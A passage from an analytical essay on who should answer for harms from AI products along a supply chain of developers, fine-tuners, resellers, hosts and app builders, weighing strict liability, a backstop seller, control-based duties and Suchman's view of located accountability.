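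She argued that producers are in the best position to improve the software they release, and that liability would push them to take extraordinary care. They can usually bear the cost better than the person who is hurt. Claims also cost less when the victim does not have to prove that somebody inside a company was careless. She had criticised producers for disclaiming liability for software they own, and strict liability would counter that habit. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* notes that courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the last century, but that such disclaimers survive in software contracts.

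*Opening the sources of accountability*, a reply to Nissenbaum in the journal First Monday, rejects strict liability for software as unjust and bad for innovation. It distinguishes mistakes that a careful review could catch from failures in conditions the designers did not foresee, as when an American missile-warning system mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet attack. Designers who had to prepare for every such possibility might never finish a working system. The article instead recommends a high standard of care combined with open-source development, in which many people inspect the code and put their reputations behind it.

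The worry about innovation is more serious for a new cancer treatment than for a talking bear. Open inspection also works less well for AI models than for ordinary programs. A programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, but nobody can tell that a refusal is missing by reading billions of weights. People have to run tests to find out. Few of the public model cards that Han and Takahashi examined mentioned any safety aims or measures.

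Character.AI is a harder case for strict liability. The company behind the app settled with Garcia in January 2026 but filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy that October, so people with other claims may not receive full payment. A company that could not pay damages in full also has less reason to prevent harm. Suppose that testing a product costs €20,000 and removes a one-in-ten chance of paying €500,000 in damages. The company can expect to save €50,000 (0.1 × €500,000), so the test is worth the money. But a company with only €100,000 cannot lose more than that, which reduces the expected saving to €10,000, less than the cost of the test.

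Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive, as could making a richer supplier liable too. Neither would be enough after a biological attack, when the damage might exceed what an insurer or a supplier could pay. The victims might also never learn which model the attacker used.

### A backstop for the victim

Nissenbaum did not expect liability to be enough on its own, and her first recommendation was to keep it distinct from accountability. Liability exists to compensate the victim, so once one company has paid in full, the others may owe the victim nothing. Accountability depends on what each person did, so several people can be fully accountable for the same harm, and holding one to account does not excuse the rest.

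A law could therefore make one company a backstop that injured people can always claim from, without assuming that this company could have prevented every harm. The seller of the finished product is a sensible choice because its customers know who it is. Without a backstop, Hopkins and colleagues warn, injured people may go from one company's support desk to another without finding help.

Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention reduces it before it happens. In the wrong-dose case, the reseller could stop the model within minutes, the fine-tuner could correct the weights, and the pharmacy chain could compensate its customer. Both the fine-tuner and the chain would have to run tests to prevent the next error. A backstop at the pharmacy chain guarantees only compensation, unless the chain's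 contracts oblige the other companies to do their parts.

*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examines 1,060 AI incidents and finds that most efforts to make amends remain at an early, symbolic stage. FoloToy went further by taking its toys off sale and changing the bear, but only after OpenAI had suspended its access.

### Duties that follow control

Another answer gives each duty to the party with the power to fulfil it, since it makes little sense to give a company a duty it cannot carry out. FoloToy would have to test its bear in long conversations, and OpenAI would have to monitor FoloToy's account and suspend it if necessary. This approach suits mitigation particularly well, because a company cannot monitor requests it never receives or close an account on somebody else's server.

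The rule also protects people from being held responsible for things they have little power over. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the example of a human therapist who oversees several chatbots and takes over when one gives an answer that is on a list of warning signs. They argue that the therapist has little real power but takes the blame if something goes wrong. A rule based on control would place more of the responsibility on the company that designed the service and decided how many conversations one therapist should oversee.

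A company might escape its duties under such a rule by giving up control. If only present control counted, OpenAI would have fewer duties after publishing gpt-oss than a developer that kept its model on its own servers. FoloToy also gave up some control by letting parents choose the model inside the bear. The rule therefore has to cover the decision to hand over control, which both companies made while they still had that control.

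Whoever hosts the model behind Alilo's toy rabbit can cut off its access but may not know which account belongs to the toy, so control without knowledge is not enough. In other cases, the companies may be unable to work out who had control over the harm. According to the legal site Jotwell's review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper, it may be impossible to tell which company, or even which combination of companies, caused a particular output.

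The rule would therefore also have to require companies with control to find out what that control affects, for example by asking their customers what they are making. This would bring it close to Suchman's view.

### Each party answers for its own part and its hand-offs

On Suchman's view, each party answers for what it could see and do from its own position. The base developer would therefore run the main tests for severe misuse, a responsibility OpenAI accepted when it tested gpt-oss by attacking it. A fine-tuner would compare its model before and after training, a reseller would check that it supplies the model it advertises, and an application builder would test the finished product. For mitigation, the host would monitor traffic, and the application builder would deal with the product's users.

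Each party would also answer for its hand-offs, including any test results, known faults and complaints it failed to pass on. The maker of the Therac-25, for example, made no special effort to tell the other clinics using the machine, even after an injured patient sued in 1985.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose a similar division. Base developers would provide documentation, test results and safety guarantees, companies downstream would rely on these through contracts, and independent auditors would check the claims at different points. They call accountability "composable" because each layer answers for its own contribution and passes assurance along the chain. Neumann and Singh's argument implies a limit to how much assurance can be passed on this way. The Therac-25's software had a good record in earlier machines but still contributed to deaths. An application builder can use the documentation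 to decide what to test, but still has to run the tests.

The fine-tuned models on Hugging Face are the hardest case for the located view. Their makers, the base developers, Hugging Face and the people who downloaded the models could all have tested them. Each was responsible for their own part, but there was often no sign that anyone had done any testing.

### Shared responsibility can become nobody's

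Critics can say this always happens when everyone is responsible. Hopkins and colleagues describe a "nobody's fault" environment in which every company can plausibly blame another. In the excuse Gotterbarn describes, people list everyone who failed on a project, then argue that with so many failures nobody in particular is to blame. He calls this absurd because the excuse begins by admitting the failures. Nissenbaum found a milder version among investigators of the Therac-25, who documented poor engineering and testing but said they did not wish to criticise the manufacturer or anyone else.

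The best reply is that explanations do not divide the way costs do. If four companies share damages of €500,000 equally, each pays €125,000, but each still owes a full explanation of its own conduct. Gotterbarn, following the philosopher John Ladd, adds that several people can be responsible to different degrees, and that a person can be responsible without being the direct cause.

That is a good account of what companies owe, but it gives them no reason to provide what they owe. The fine-tuners on Hugging Face may owe explanations that nobody will ask for. A company can also define its own part very narrowly. Gotterbarn tells of a contractor that had to build a shoulder-held missile launcher able to destroy helicopters with 97% efficiency. The launcher did this, but it sometimes overheated and killed the person firing it. The contractor went to court for its final payment, arguing that the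 weapon fully met the specification.

A fine-tuner whose contract mentioned only the accuracy of medical answers could defend its model's lost refusals in the same way. Someone outside the two companies, such as a regulator, a court or a hub, would need to decide what each part must include. For public fine-tunes, the minimum could be a short safety test before and after training. The seller of a finished product could have a duty to test the whole, since otherwise nobody might be responsible for faults that arise from combining parts.

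### Relations that do not scale

Learning from the people who use a technology takes time. In the most demanding of Widder and Nafus's three remedies, a team can spend about two years with a community to produce a single form. An AI company with hundreds of thousands of customers cannot work with each one this way, and requiring companies to try could leave only the largest in business.

But most duties at a hand-off require much less contact. A reseller can ask on a sign-up form whether children will use the product, and a developer can send the same warning about long conversations to every customer. If these companies pass the questions and warnings on, no one has to know the whole chain. They can save the expensive visits and joint tests for products that could do serious harm, such as an app that gives medical advice.

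Information may become less accurate as it passes between companies, though. *AI Supply Chains* examines a company that must explain its AI's predictions but relies partly on explanations from its suppliers, and reports that the explanations became less accurate as the chain grew longer and wider. Warnings about a model's faults might degrade similarly if each reseller shortened them or applied them only to its own service. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed often filled in safety documents to get a release approved, so asking more companies for more forms could add a lot of paperwork without anyone finding a fault.

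### Rival firms and malicious users

Suchman developed her account among colleagues and willing partners. Most release chains are less friendly, since a company may compete with its own customers.

Suchman's defenders can point out that the law firm had serious conflicts too, including management's secret plan to send the coders' work abroad. Her argument that people are answerable for their part does not depend on goodwill, although her method of learning together does. Where companies do not trust one another, a contract or a law can require them to share information, as the EU's AI Act does for many companies that build on general-purpose models.

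Such demands can still meet strong resistance. In *The Politics of AI Systems Are Inextricable from Their Supply Chains*, Gansky uses three years of emails, obtained through a freedom of information request, to follow transit planners in Oregon who insisted that their AI vendor be transparent and accountable. The planners and the vendor came into conflict, and Gansky argues that the case shows that AI tools that depend on data supply chains face fundamental limits on how ethical and suited to their setting they can be. If public officials had this much trouble with their own vendor, a small toymaker will probably have more with a developer two steps away.

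Malicious users are a harder problem, because no contract will make someone planning a poisoning tell the pharmacy. But the companies involved can still act. OpenAI did not need a real attacker's cooperation to find out what one might do with gpt-oss, and a host can look for suspicious requests whether or not its customers like it. Percy and d'Avila Garcez would also hold users accountable, through enforced rules and, in some contexts, legal responsibility for misuse, but they stress that this should not shift the blame away from developers.

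An attacker who runs a downloaded model can avoid all the monitoring. OpenAI therefore has to answer for its decision to publish gpt-oss, including how much danger it was willing to accept. Suchman's account explains why OpenAI owes that answer, but it gives no way to decide how much danger is too much.
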